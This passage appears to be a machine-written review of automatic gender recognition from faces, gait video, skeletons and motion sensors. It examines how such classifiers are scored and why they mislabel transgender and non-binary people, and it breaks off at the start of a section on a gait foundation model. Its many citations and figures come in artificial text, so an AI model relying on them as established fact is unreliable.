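# Gender inference from gait and motion-sensor data: do the errors and harms of earlier gender recognition carry over?

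## Sex, gender and the meaning of a classification error

Automatic gender recognition software assigns a gender or sex label to a person from a photograph, a voice, a way of walking or some other trace. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) lists advertising, security and healthcare among the fields that already use it. The best-known systems work from faces. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) reports that commercial services, tested on photographs, mislabelled transgender people (whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth) more often than cisgender people (for whom the two match). The services had no label for non-binary people, whose gender is neither simply man nor simply woman.

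Other systems infer gender from movement, using either video of people walking or inertial sensors, the accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones, watches and headsets that measure acceleration and rotation. Several of these systems score close to perfect on standard tests, but researchers have run those tests with almost no participants they knew to be transgender. Some suitable data exist. *An Example Analysis for a Gender-inclusive Approach in Sport and Exercise Science* sorts people with Fitbit records into five gender categories, including transgender and non-binary, but it does so to compare the groups and does not test whether software could label them.

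Gender recognition errors have been measured for faces, but there is very little such evidence for movement. Krohn, in the Stanford student paper *Gait Recognition in Interaction with Queer Citizens*, and Ovalle, Liang and Boyd (2023), in *Should they?*, a position paper on smartphone sensors, reason from the evidence on faces and expect motion systems to repeat the same mistakes. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a mistake.

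### Four things a label can refer to

The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a consensus report for the US National Institutes of Health, defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary characteristics. Software developers rarely have data on any of these. They work from recorded sex, the entry in a register, medical file or dataset, which is usually the sex written down at birth.

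Even that entry can come from more than one source. UK Biobank, a British health study of half a million people, took participants' sex from a central registry and then let some of them correct it, so the field may mix health service records with self-reports. *Effects of sex and gender on the etiologies and presentation*, a review of psychiatric research, points out that "sex" often means a survey answer in clinical studies and the presence or absence of a Y chromosome in genetic ones.

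Gender identity is the gender a person says they are, which may be man, woman, another gender or none. Gender expression is how a person signals gender to others through dress, manner and movement. Perceived gender is the gender that others infer, and it depends on the observer as well as the person observed.

For most people all four match, so everyday speech can use one word for them. They do not match for Sam, an invented person. His recorded sex is female, because a midwife registered him that way and his hospital file still lists him as female. His gender identity is man. His expression is masculine, with short hair and clothes that most people around him think of as masculine. His perceived gender changes with how people encounter him. Shop assistants who see him say "sir", while callers who hear only his voice say "madam".

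Suppose a program processes a recording of Sam's walk and returns "female". The output matches his file but is wrong about Sam. It also misgenders him, which means treating or labelling a person as a gender they are not by their own account. If the program had returned "male", it would have been right about Sam but counted as an error against his file. A non-binary person is worse off, because a program with two labels can match their file but has no label that matches them.

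Machines can also classify the same person differently, as Sam's callers and shop assistants do. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that two facial analysis systems assigned different genders to Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a man and the lead researcher of the face audit.

Readers can interpret a system's error rate only if they know its target label, which is the answer the system is trained to give and scored against.

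### Which target is the right one?

Critics of gender recognition hold that only the person concerned can say what their gender is. Quaresmini and Zanotti treat gender as a matter of self-identification, so someone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. They argue that the features software extracts from a face correlate at best with sex, so a product sold as telling women from men in practice comes closer to telling female from male. They add that companies typically publish nothing to clarify whether their product is meant to classify sex or gender. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes examined how technical papers on gender recognition use the word "gender". According to Ovalle and colleagues, Keyes objects that researchers too often treat gender as binary, unchanging and identifiable from the body.

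The critics' claim that gender "cannot be inferred" from such features combines two ideas. The first is that a person's own account takes precedence over a measurement that conflicts with it. The second is that the features do not predict gender statistically, which is too strong if taken literally. Most people are cisgender, so anything that predicts recorded sex well will also predict gender identity well across a whole population. But it will be wrong about the small group the critics have in mind, people whose gender identity differs from their recorded sex.

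Many medical researchers would say that they set out to predict sex, not gender. Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, describe their task as classifying "sex", with two possible answers. *OpenMHC* (2026), which covers models trained on wearable data, labels the equivalent task "BiologicalSex" and codes female as 0 and male as 1. The choice of term can follow from the data. *Socioeconomic differences in the prevalence, treatment and control*, a study of heart and metabolic risk in the British biobank, uses "sex" throughout because the biobank does not comprehensively capture gender identity. Engineers who work on gait are less consistent. *A Framework For Gait-Based User Demography Estimation Using Inertial Sensors* (2024) describes its classifier, which uses sensors on the pelvis, as identifying "gender".

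Official advice is split on whether to collect sex or gender. The National Academies recommend that the National Institutes of Health collect gender by default, and sex only where bodily traits matter, as in screening for disease. Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, written for the British government, recommends nearly the reverse, with sex at birth collected by default. Sullivan also rejects the phrase "assigned at birth", on the view that sex is fixed at conception and a birth certificate only records it. The term "recorded sex" describes what is in the file without settling that dispute. Both documents treat sex and gender identity as distinct and warn against using one question or variable for both, which is the point that matters most for counting errors.

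It seems fair to let builders choose whether to predict sex or gender, provided they state which. A clinic deciding whom to invite for a screening test may have good reason to predict sex. But the builder's choice does not determine what counts as an error when someone else uses the output later. If a shop's software greets Sam as "madam", it has made a mistake about Sam, even if the engineers trained it on hospital files.

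### How researchers score a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Researchers train it on a set of labeled recordings, called the training set, by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. They then run it on a test set, which contains recordings of people who were not in the training set.

Wang and colleagues built a model called Sensori, which condenses a day of wrist movement into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They then fitted a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a score for sex. They fitted the formula to data from participants in most of England and applied it, unchanged, to participants from Scotland, Wales and north-east England, and to three further groups in China, England and the United States.

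Accuracy is the share of people in the test set whose output matches their target label. The pelvis classifier reached 76%. Most classifiers produce a score, so accuracy depends on the cut-off someone chooses between "female" and "male". Krohn describes a 2019 competition team that averaged three predictions and labelled a walker a man whenever the average exceeded 0.5.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, researchers often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Draw one person at random from each class and compare their scores. The AUROC is the probability that the classifier has put the two in the right order, with ties counting as half:

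AUROC = P(score of a random member of class A > score of a random member of class B) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For sex, Sensori scored between 0.969 and 0.996 across the four groups. When Wang and colleagues gave the same kind of formula only the average and spread of each person's acceleration, it scored between 0.536 and 0.635. An AUROC of 0.969 means that the classifier ranks about 97 in 100 random pairs of one male and one female in the right order, not that it labels 96.9% of people correctly.

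Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier works for a small group, whether it is scored against recorded sex or gender identity. *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions* reports that 1.11% of participants in the American *All of Us* health database have a gender identity different from their sex at birth. In a population of 100,000 with that proportion, suppose a classifier returns the recorded sex of 99% of people, cisgender or not. Its accuracy against recorded sex is 99%. Against gender identity, the same outputs are 97.9% accurate overall, a drop that few readers of a results table would notice. But for the 1,110 people whose gender identity differs from their recorded sex, accuracy falls from 99% to at most 1%.

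The AUROC is no more informative. Suppose a classifier separated cisgender men and women perfectly, and gave every transgender man a score typical of men and every transgender woman a score typical of women. If a share *p* of each recorded sex is transgender, the AUROC against recorded sex would be exactly 1 − *p*, or 0.989 when *p* is 1.11%. A classifier that instead scored everyone according to their recorded sex would have an AUROC of 1. Both values are very high, although the two classifiers score every transgender person in opposite ways.

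In most health cohorts the difference would be even smaller. *Mapping diversity in gender identity and gender roles across sex and age* reports 32 transgender men and women and 34 non-binary people among 63,190 Dutch participants, together roughly one in a thousand. In a cohort like this, a classifier could get a near-perfect overall score almost regardless of how it classifies transgender people.

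The remedy is to measure the classifier's accuracy separately for transgender men, transgender women and everyone else. The face audit did this, using the gender labels that people had attached to their own pictures, and found average accuracy of 98.3% for women and 70.5% for transgender men. These figures are not directly comparable with Sensori's 0.996, which is a different measure and was scored against the sex recorded in a cohort's files rather than self-described gender.

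### The argument from faces to movement

Krohn begins with psychological research showing that observers infer gender from swaying hips and swaggering shoulders, and that walkers can deliberately change what observers infer. Gait is therefore a social signal of gender even without a computer. The software Krohn discusses sorts walkers into two classes and learns from narrow samples. One database popular with gait researchers, compiled at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers 124 people, of whom 93 are men and 31 are women. Krohn concludes from this that transgender people will be vulnerable "for the same reasons they are under facial recognition", namely samples drawn from the cisgender majority. Krohn expects the harm to occur at police cameras and airport checkpoints, where a mismatch between body and document already leads to searches and harassment.

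That paper raises the fear that software will misread people's gender, and also the fear that it will read people so well that it exposes a sexual orientation they had kept private. Both could come true for different people or different products, but evidence of high accuracy would reduce the first fear and increase the second.

Ovalle and colleagues emphasize that people choose to treat gender as having two values, to predict it from a phone's accelerometer, and to use where a person carries the phone as a clue, since some garments have no pockets and some people carry a phone in a purse or a bra. They cite the face audit as evidence that such systems fail people outside the binary, and expect phone-based prediction to repeat the same assumptions. The harms they fear include persistent dress advertisements aimed at a transgender man, the exposure of a concealed gender history to an employer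 or landlord, and automated decisions about work, housing or healthcare based on a wrong label. They acknowledge that the effects of algorithmic bias on queer people are "understudied".

They also object to the idea that software should detect gender passively from a body, and this objection would apply even to a detector that made no errors. It is therefore separate from the prediction that motion systems will make errors.

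That prediction, which the two papers share, comes down to three premises:

1. Motion systems share the labels and data of face systems: two categories, and samples made up almost entirely of cisgender people.
2. They will therefore fail the same people.
3. Those failures will do the same harm.

Neither paper measured how a motion system labels transgender people, so the argument depends on an inference from facial systems. The inference is sound for non-binary people, and needs no experiment, because a program with two labels cannot return a third. It is much weaker for transgender men and women, because two systems with the same labels and similarly composed samples can still err on different people when they work from different signals. A photograph shows hair and make-up, for example, which a wrist sensor does not register. How a classifier would label Sam's stride depends on bodies,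 habits and perhaps hormones, and cannot be determined from the labels alone.

The premise about harm is also incomplete, because the harm from a wrong label depends on the decision or form of address that it leads to. Cameras at a checkpoint and a research model run on anonymous wrist recordings could make the same mistake about Sam with very different results. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with the record of gender recognition from faces, where the argument starts.

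## Errors recorded in gender recognition from faces

Keyes published a survey of technical papers in 2018, a year before Scheuerman and colleagues' audit. Keyes searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences in pattern recognition, the field that includes facial recognition, and found 58 relevant papers from 1995 to 2017. Some presented a gender classifier, while others used gender only to test a more general method.

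Keyes checked each paper for three assumptions about gender, counting an assumption whether the engineers stated it or only relied on it. Keyes found that 55 papers (94.8%) treated gender as binary, 42 (72.4%) as immutable and 35 (60.3%) as physiological, meaning visible in the body. Among the papers chiefly about gender, 82.1% treated it as physiological.

Many of the remaining papers did not discuss the point, and some tied gender to beards and lipstick instead of anatomy, so the lower figures do not mean that the engineers behind them took a more flexible view. Keyes also had to use judgement in coding the papers, particularly for immutability, where there was sometimes only a passing remark to go on. One team, puzzled by a picture tagged as female, wrote that they suspected it showed "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be transgender.

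Keyes counted assumptions and predicted from them that the software would misclassify transgender people, but did not count errors. Keyes also read 12 further papers that used such software as a research tool, mostly to study social media. None noted any limit in how the software models gender, but one compared its output with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. The software returned "female" for 82% of 2,433 users who described themselves with words like "wife" or "mother", and "male" for 86% of 2,033 who used words like "husband" or "dude". Most of these people were presumably cisgender, so the software seems to have made many mistakes even on people its two labels fit, although a profile picture does not always show the account's owner.

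*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that errors of this kind can be concentrated in one group. They tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ on 1,270 faces, and compared results for women and men with darker and lighter skin. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study had no separate category for transgender people, so it did not measure error rates for them.

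### The 2019 test on self-labelled photographs

Scheuerman and colleagues began with the documentation of ten commercial services. Eight offered a gender classifier, and all eight used two categories. These were "male" and "female" except at Clarifai, a small American company, whose "gender appearance" classifier returned "masculine" or "feminine".

Some services returned a probability with the gender label. It was never below 0.5, because the software chose the likelier of two options. Clarifai scored one young woman standing next to a statue at 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, and so labeled her female. A developer who stored only the label could not have known that the two scores were nearly equal.

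To measure errors, the researchers used Instagram photographs of people who had stated their own gender. Seven acquaintances, all queer, transgender or non-binary, suggested terms that people use for their gender. The researchers chose seven that were common as hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. "Genderqueer" usually describes someone who does not fit the categories of man and woman, and "agender" someone who has no gender. For each hashtag, the researchers collected 350 photographs from public posts, 2,450 in total, each showing a single clear, unfiltered face that was at least three-quarters visible.

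They then submitted the photographs to the gender classifiers of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. "Male" counted as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" for #woman and #transwoman. These are the shares that each service labelled correctly:

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
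| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

On average, the services mislabelled 29.5% of trans men, about twelve times the 2.4% rate for photographs tagged #man. They mislabelled 12.7% of trans women, about seven times the rate for #woman. All four services made errors more often on trans men and trans women, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. IBM mislabelled 20 of the 350 trans women and Clarifai 79. Amazon mislabelled 134 of the 350 trans men and Clarifai 84. With samples of this size, chance could shift an error rate near 30% by about five percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference between trans men and other men.

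Three patterns in the results need separate explanations. The systems misclassify transgender people more often than cisgender people, misclassify trans men more often than trans women, and always misclassify people who are neither men nor women.

### Why transgender people fared worse

Scheuerman and colleagues blame the training data, which they think probably included few or no transgender people, or only those whose appearance was typical of cisgender men and women. They could not check this because the companies do not disclose what they trained their classifiers on.

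The explanation is plausible given how a face classifier works. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the software finds the face, crops the picture to it, evens out size and lighting, and extracts features such as the distances between key points or the texture of the image. A trans man's lips, jaw, eyes or cheeks may have a shape that the software associates with women. If nearly everyone in the training set was cisgender, the software would not have learned that a man can have such features.

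Evidence from surgery supports the idea that facial structure affects gender recognition. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a medical review, describes a test of neural networks, a type of trainable classifier, on pictures of trans women before and after facial surgery. The networks misclassified about half of the pictures taken before surgery. They correctly labelled 97% of those taken afterwards, similar to their rate for cisgender women. If the patients wore their hair and make-up much the same way in both sets of pictures, the change in facial structure accounts for most of the improvement. No single error rate applies to all trans women, since the rate was about 50% for patients awaiting surgery and 12.7% for women who had posted pictures of themselves on Instagram.

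The role of hair and make-up is less clear. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that hairstyle seems to influence even systems meant to analyse only the face. But Muthukumar and colleagues, cited by Scheuerman and colleagues, found that hair length did not predict whether a service classified someone's gender correctly, while eyes, cheeks and lips did. People can wear make-up on their eyes and lips, so this result does not separate the effects of anatomy and styling either.

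Individual photographs in the 2019 collection are inconclusive. Microsoft's service misclassified a bearded trans man holding up a syringe, apparently for a testosterone injection. Amazon's was the only service to label as female a shirtless trans man with visible scars from chest surgery. Cisgender people with unconventional looks may also be misclassified. Clarifai's service gave a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket the wrong label with 95% confidence, while the other services all labelled her correctly.

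### Why trans men fared worse than trans women

Scheuerman and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between trans men and trans women. The training pictures labelled "male" may have covered a narrower range of looks than those labelled "female", which would have led the software to accept more kinds of face as female. Or the trans women in the collection may have presented themselves more conventionally than the trans men. The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the first concerns the companies' data and the second who happened to post.

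The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the services set their cut-offs between "female" and "male" in different places. Amazon was 4.0 points more accurate for #woman than for #man, which suggests that it leans towards answering "female". That would raise accuracy for trans women and lower it for trans men, and Amazon had the widest gap between those two groups, at 28.9 points. Clarifai was 3.2 points more accurate for #man than for #woman, and its gap was only 1.4 points, or five photographs. IBM and Microsoft fall between these two services, in the same order on both measures.

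A small lean towards one label could have a large effect on transgender people if their scores tend to lie near the middle of the scale. Moving the cut-off would then change many of their labels but few of cisgender people's, since most cisgender people would score far from it. This is an inference from four services, and it does not explain everything. Clarifai leaned towards "male" and still did no better with trans men than with trans women, so trans men would probably remain at some disadvantage even if the cut-off favoured neither label.

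The gap between trans men and trans women ranged from almost nothing to nearly 29 points among four products doing the same task on the same pictures. It is therefore a weak basis for predicting errors in gender recognition from movement.

### Why non-binary people never got a correct label

Scheuerman and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 0% for the 1,050 photographs tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer or #agender. They assigned this figure without counting, because none of the four services had a label that could be right. If these photographs count as errors, the services labelled about half of the whole collection correctly, although non-binary people make up a far larger share of the collection than of any population.

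Software that sorts people into only two genders misclassifies non-binary people, however good the classifier is. Adding photographs of non-binary people to the training set would not help, because the software would still assign each of them to one of the two classes. A company would have to change the classes or stop classifying people by gender.

The services also disagreed about which wrong label to give. For one agender person in a T-shirt reading "not cis", three services returned male and Amazon returned female. Scheuerman and colleagues give examples of this kind but no totals, so they don't show whether one wrong label was more common. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, found that software that guesses gender from writing mostly labelled non-binary authors as female.

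### How far the 2019 figures can be trusted

People choose the pictures they post and are likely to share ones taken after they have put effort into their appearance. The researchers then dropped every picture that was blurred, filtered or partly hidden. They describe the conditions as ideal for the software. Security camera images would contain less detail, so the software might make more errors on them. However, some people may have used #transman on pictures from early in their transition, which would raise the error rate.

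Hashtags are an imperfect record of identity too. Many posts carried several of them. A trans man may tag himself simply #man, so the comparison groups were not purely cisgender, which would make the measured difference between cisgender and transgender people smaller than the real one. Someone who uses #transwoman may also be non-binary and not want the label "female", so some labels counted as right would be wrong. Even so, a person's own hashtag is better evidence of gender identity than the usual alternative, a stranger's judgment of the picture.

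The researchers did not analyse skin tone, so their results do not show whether darker-skinned trans women face both the disadvantage found in *Gender Shades* and the one found here. To protect the people in the pictures, the team never published the collection and destroyed the files when they finished, so no one can repeat the test exactly.

The rates therefore describe four products as they worked in 2019. They show that face classifiers have made these errors on a large scale, but not how often any current product makes them.

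### Face services in 2025 and 2026

Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, checked the public documentation of three services against 19 recommended practices. Face++ and Amazon's Rekognition still sort faces into two genders. Google removed gender labels from its image service in February 2020, on the grounds that appearance is not a reliable guide to gender, and now labels people as "person". This was a smaller change for Google than it would be for its competitors, because Google had never offered a separate gender classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*.

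Amazon now states in its documentation that Rekognition's predictions are intended for statistics, not for categorising anyone's gender identity. According to Biometric Update, Scheuerman objected that Amazon cannot make its customers respect this, and that the statistics would miscount transgender people anyway. The 2019 results support the second objection. A shop using that year's Amazon service to count its visitors would have counted more than a third of the trans men as women, if its trans customers looked like those on Instagram.

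Two of the three services are therefore still certain to misclassify non-binary people. Ferreira and Valença did not measure error rates for trans men and trans women, because they examined documents and did not run any photographs through the software. They looked for existing research on bias against LGBTI+ people in these services and found a "significant gap".

A test on a different group suggests that errors are still concentrated among particular groups of people. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) compared Rekognition and Clarifai on photographs of people with and without Down syndrome. Both services correctly labelled 85% of the photographs of men with Down syndrome. For other men, Rekognition was correct on 94% and Clarifai on 97%. Rekognition made no mistakes on women with Down syndrome. As with Amazon's results for trans men in 2019, some men whose faces differ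 from the typical male face were labelled female. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not show how accurately Rekognition labels trans men now.

### Free classifiers and general models

Much current research relies on free face classifiers, often to study whether image generators draw too many men in certain jobs. Some of these tools score very well on computer-generated faces. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace's answer matched the gender the researchers had specified for 99.7% of faces, and DeepFace's matched for 92.7%. Image generators asked for a man tend to draw a typical one, so these scores are little evidence of how accurate the tools are for people who look less typical.

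Real faces are harder to classify. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested the tools on 739 photographs of real people and found accuracies of 97.0% for FairFace, 86.7% for a third tool called InsightFace and 81.5% for DeepFace. This study also scored them on two genders.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) nonetheless used DeepFace to label each of 8,100 generated images "Man" or "Woman". In a check of 50 images, 48 labels matched one person's judgement. The paper states that the labels measure how a figure would look to others, not how anyone identifies. Appearance is all that can be measured for invented people, but the same tool would have the problems reported in 2019 if it were applied to photographs of real people.

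Large general models accept a picture with a written question and reply in words, so their design doesn't restrict them to two genders. Researchers often impose that restriction themselves. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle text, images and sound, told each model to choose "male" or "female". *Beyond Content* (2025) allowed "neither" but excluded those answers from its percentages. Both methods would leave non-binary people out of the results, even if the model could give another answer.

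Offering "nonbinary" as a third answer does not make much difference either. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a general-purpose model, InternVL2-8B, to label 5,675,715 figures in generated pictures, with "nonbinary" and "cannot tell" among the options. The model assigned "nonbinary" 332 times, or about once in 17,000. The figures were imaginary, so these labels were neither right nor wrong, but the result suggests that the model would seldom apply the label to photographs of real people.

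Using the non-binary label more often would not necessarily be an improvement. A picture does not show whether someone is non-binary, and a model that applied the label to everyone who looked androgynous would misgender many cisgender people and still miss most non-binary people. "Cannot tell" may be the better answer. InternVL2-8B did give that answer, but mainly when shade, blur or clothing hid the person, so it appears to have treated a clear view of someone as enough to determine their gender.

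The best recent evidence that general models misgender real people comes from FHIBE, a collection of photographs released in 2025 by Sony's research arm, Sony AI. It contains pictures of nearly 2,000 paid volunteers from more than 80 countries, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. The volunteers stated their own pronouns, so researchers can compare a model's output with those pronouns instead of a stranger's guess. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* reports that some models misgendered people because of their hairstyles. General models in particular tended to link long hair with "she", according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*.

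A model that relies on hair will make different mistakes from one that relies on the jaw. The hair-based model may correctly classify a trans woman with long hair whom an older classifier would have labeled male, but misclassify a cisgender man with a ponytail. Researchers cannot tell from pronouns alone whether transgender people are still misclassified more often overall, because a trans man and a cisgender man may both go by "he". They would also have to ask the volunteers whether they are transgender.

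## How gender is inferred from video and 3D recordings of walking

Video of someone walking shows much of what a photograph shows, including hair and clothes, along with the proportions of the whole body and how its parts move. Psychologists began to separate these kinds of information in the 1970s with point-light displays, films that show only bright dots at a walker's joints. They wanted to know whether viewers can tell men from women by the dots alone and, if so, whether they go by the shape the dots form or by how the dots move. Whether software relies on shape or movement matters too, because people can change how they move far more easily than the width of their shoulders.

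### What people can see in moving dots

Kozlowski and Cutting (1977), in *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display*, filmed walkers from the side with reflective tape around their joints. Observers identified the walker's sex correctly 63% of the time from the films and 46% of the time from still frames of the same walks, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy generally fell when walkers changed their speed or arm swing. Tape on the upper body helped more than tape on the lower body, though Kozlowski and Cutting reported that tape on the ankles alone was enough to identify sex. They revisited the ankle result in *Recognizing the gender of walkers from point-lights mounted on ankles: Some second thoughts* (1978).

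In *Temporal and spatial factors in gait perception that influence gender recognition*, Barclay, Cutting and Kozlowski (1978) also found that observers needed to watch a film for more than 1.6 seconds to recognize a walker's sex, and that 2.7 seconds, or about two step cycles, was enough. These findings suggested that people infer sex from movement.

The observers may instead have done poorly with the stills because they didn't recognize the dots as people. Only one of the 20 guessed that the stills showed people, according to Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld (2023), in *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification*. A side view also hides the width of the shoulders and hips. Bobbert and colleagues therefore took recordings of six men and six women on a treadmill, showed them from the front, and in some pictures joined the dots with lines to make the body easy to recognize.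 In their first experiment, 209 people judged stills and were right 63% of the time with loose dots and 70% with the lines drawn in.

A second experiment with 273 observers compared stills with films of eight strides, both with lines. Those who saw the stills first scored 68% on them and then 71% on the films. Those who saw the films first scored 75% on them and then 74% on the stills. Movement added almost nothing once observers understood what they were looking at.

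Shoulder width separated the men from the women best. In the first experiment, observers who said they relied only on the shoulders scored 77%, compared with 69% for the others. Most observers mistook the man with the narrowest shoulders for a woman. People seem largely unaware of this. After watching the films, 88% of observers said that movement had helped them, most often movement of the hips, and only 25% mentioned anything that a still image would also show.

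The design favoured shape over movement. Bobbert and colleagues chose men and women with matching speed and cadence (steps per minute), which removed a real difference in how the sexes walk, and they left the figures at their true size, so observers could use height. An earlier experiment by Davis and Gao scaled every walker to the same height and found accuracy of 57% for stills and 69% for films, though its stills showed only separate dots. Twelve walkers is also a small sample for a claim about shoulders. A safer conclusion is that shape alone can account for most of the accuracy people achieve when they see a walker from the front. That accuracy is modest with or without movement. A meta-analysis that Bobbert and colleagues cite puts average accuracy for films at 66% from the side and 71% from the front or at an angle.

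### Shape, sway and the difference between male and masculine

With animated figures, researchers can vary shape and movement independently, which they cannot do with real walkers. Mather and Murdoch (1994) gave figures a male or female torso and, separately, male or female sway, and concluded that observers judged gender by the sway. Bobbert and colleagues object that such figures may not move like any real person. Troje (2002) also separated structure from dynamics, using point-light walkers. Bobbert and colleagues say he found the two about equally important, while *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) says he found that dynamics identify gender better.

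Johnson and Tassinary (2005), in *Perceiving Sex Directly and Indirectly*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They varied the waist-to-hip ratio of animated walkers and, separately, how much the shoulders swaggered and the hips swayed. Body shape strongly and directly affected whether observers answered "male" or "female". Observers looked mostly at the waist and hips, though they looked there less when the researchers had told them the walker's sex in advance. Movement could also decide the answer, but indirectly, because observers judged the walk to be masculine or feminine and inferred the walker's sex from that.

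These two judgements can differ. When observers answer both questions about the same point-light walkers, they call walkers feminine about as often as they call them female, but they call some walkers male much more often than masculine. Software that outputs only "male" or "female" cannot distinguish looking male from looking masculine, so its users do not know whether a given answer rests on someone's build or on their manner.

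Shape and movement are also hard to separate physically. Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978), in *A biomechanical invariant for gait perception*, looked for the property that observers use when watching a walker from the side. Measures of torso structure and of how far the trunk twists both fitted the observers' answers. The two are linked because broad shoulders travel further than narrow ones when the trunk turns by the same angle.

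### From silhouettes to a label

Training gives weight to whichever cues separate the two labels, so engineers do not need to decide which cues matter. Their choice of input data determines which cues the classifier can use.

A common choice is the silhouette. The software compares each frame of video with the background and marks the pixels that belong to the walker. It then averages the silhouettes from a walking cycle into one grey picture, the gait energy image:

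G(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ B_t(x, y)

Here N is the number of frames, and B_t(x, y) is 1 if the walker covers pixel (x, y) in frame t and 0 otherwise. The chest covers its pixels in nearly every frame, so they have values close to 1. A pixel that the shin covers in 30 of 120 frames has a value of 0.25. The head and trunk appear almost white and preserve the body's outline, along with any hair or clothing that changes it. The legs and arms appear as grey fans that widen with a longer stride or a bigger arm swing. Averaging discards the order of the frames, so the same walk played backwards would produce the same picture.

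The next step turns the picture into features. One system divides a gait energy image of 88 by 128 pixels into 176 blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. The system keeps the coarse patterns and passes them to XGBoost, a classifier that builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. It identified gender correctly 95.33% of the time on OU-MVLP, an Osaka University collection of 10,307 people filmed from 14 angles.

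Its accuracy was highest from the side, at 96.32%, and fell to 92.85% at 0°, along the line of walking. People do better from the front. The swing of the legs is most visible from the side, so the software may depend on movement more than Bobbert's observers did. But a side view also shows the outline of the chest and of long hair, so the comparison does not prove this.

Newer systems add more information about the body. In *Combo-Gait*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) combine silhouettes with a 3D body model that describes each frame in 82 numbers: 69 for the pose of the joints, 10 for body shape and 3 for the direction the body faces. They tested the system on 244 people in outdoor and close-range video, some of it shot from a kilometre away, where a face would show little detail. It labelled sex correctly in 91.11% of cases, compared with 85.61% for an earlier system, but placed people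 in the right 20-year age band in only 52.25%.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding*, match colour video of walkers against written descriptions of 15 traits, using a collection they built of 242,729 recordings of 1,001 people. One trait is gender, labelled "male" or "female", which they class as a static trait of the whole body, like height and body mass, rather than a trait of motion, like arm swing or limping. Hair is also one of the 15 traits. Colour video shows the same styling that seems to mislead some face classifiers, so both kinds of system could make the same error about a man with long hair. The risk is lower with silhouettes, which keep only the outline.

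### Skeletons

A skeleton recording reduces the walker to the positions of about 20 joints in each frame, which removes hair and clothes almost entirely. It comes from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, or from software that estimates posture from ordinary video. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these sparse coordinates with the silhouette, which encodes the body's projected shape. But a skeleton also contains information about shape, such as shoulder width, which is measured by the distance between the shoulder joints.

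Sarangi, Pelah and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Perception From Gait*, tested how well people and software could infer gender from the same skeletons. They used a depth camera to record 41 adults walking on a treadmill and scaled all the figures to the same size. Twenty-one observers, watching moving dots from the front, were right 63% of the time. A recurrent neural network, which processes the frames in order, was right 76% of the time when given joint positions and 81% when given only joint velocities.

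Simpler classifiers, which received only the minimum, maximum, average and spread of each coordinate, instead did better with positions. The best of them scored 83% with positions and 76% with velocities, so whether movement or position is more useful depends partly on the software. When given 12 measures from a hospital gait laboratory, such as stride length, cadence and knee bend, the simpler classifiers scored at most 59%, which the team could not distinguish from chance.

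These numbers should be treated with some caution. Twenty-six of the 41 walkers were men, so a program that always answered "male" would score about 63% if every walker supplied the same number of clips. The study also lists an average height of 129 cm for the women, which is implausible for healthy adults. And velocities depend partly on body shape, because a joint further from the body's axis moves faster in the same turn. In a companion paper, *Neural and Neuromimetic Perception*, Sarangi, Pelah and colleagues (2020) removed structural cues and trained the network on explicit motion cues. It remained accurate, so movement alone gave this network enough information to infer gender. It also did better with upside-down walkers, who confuse human observers.

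### A gait model trained on 3,414 people

The strongest result from skeleton data comes from *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion* (Gabet, Kohn and colleagues, 2026). Developers train a foundation model on a large body of unlabelled data and then reuse it for many tasks. Gabet and colleagues wanted to predict health from movement, and sex was one of the first things they checked.

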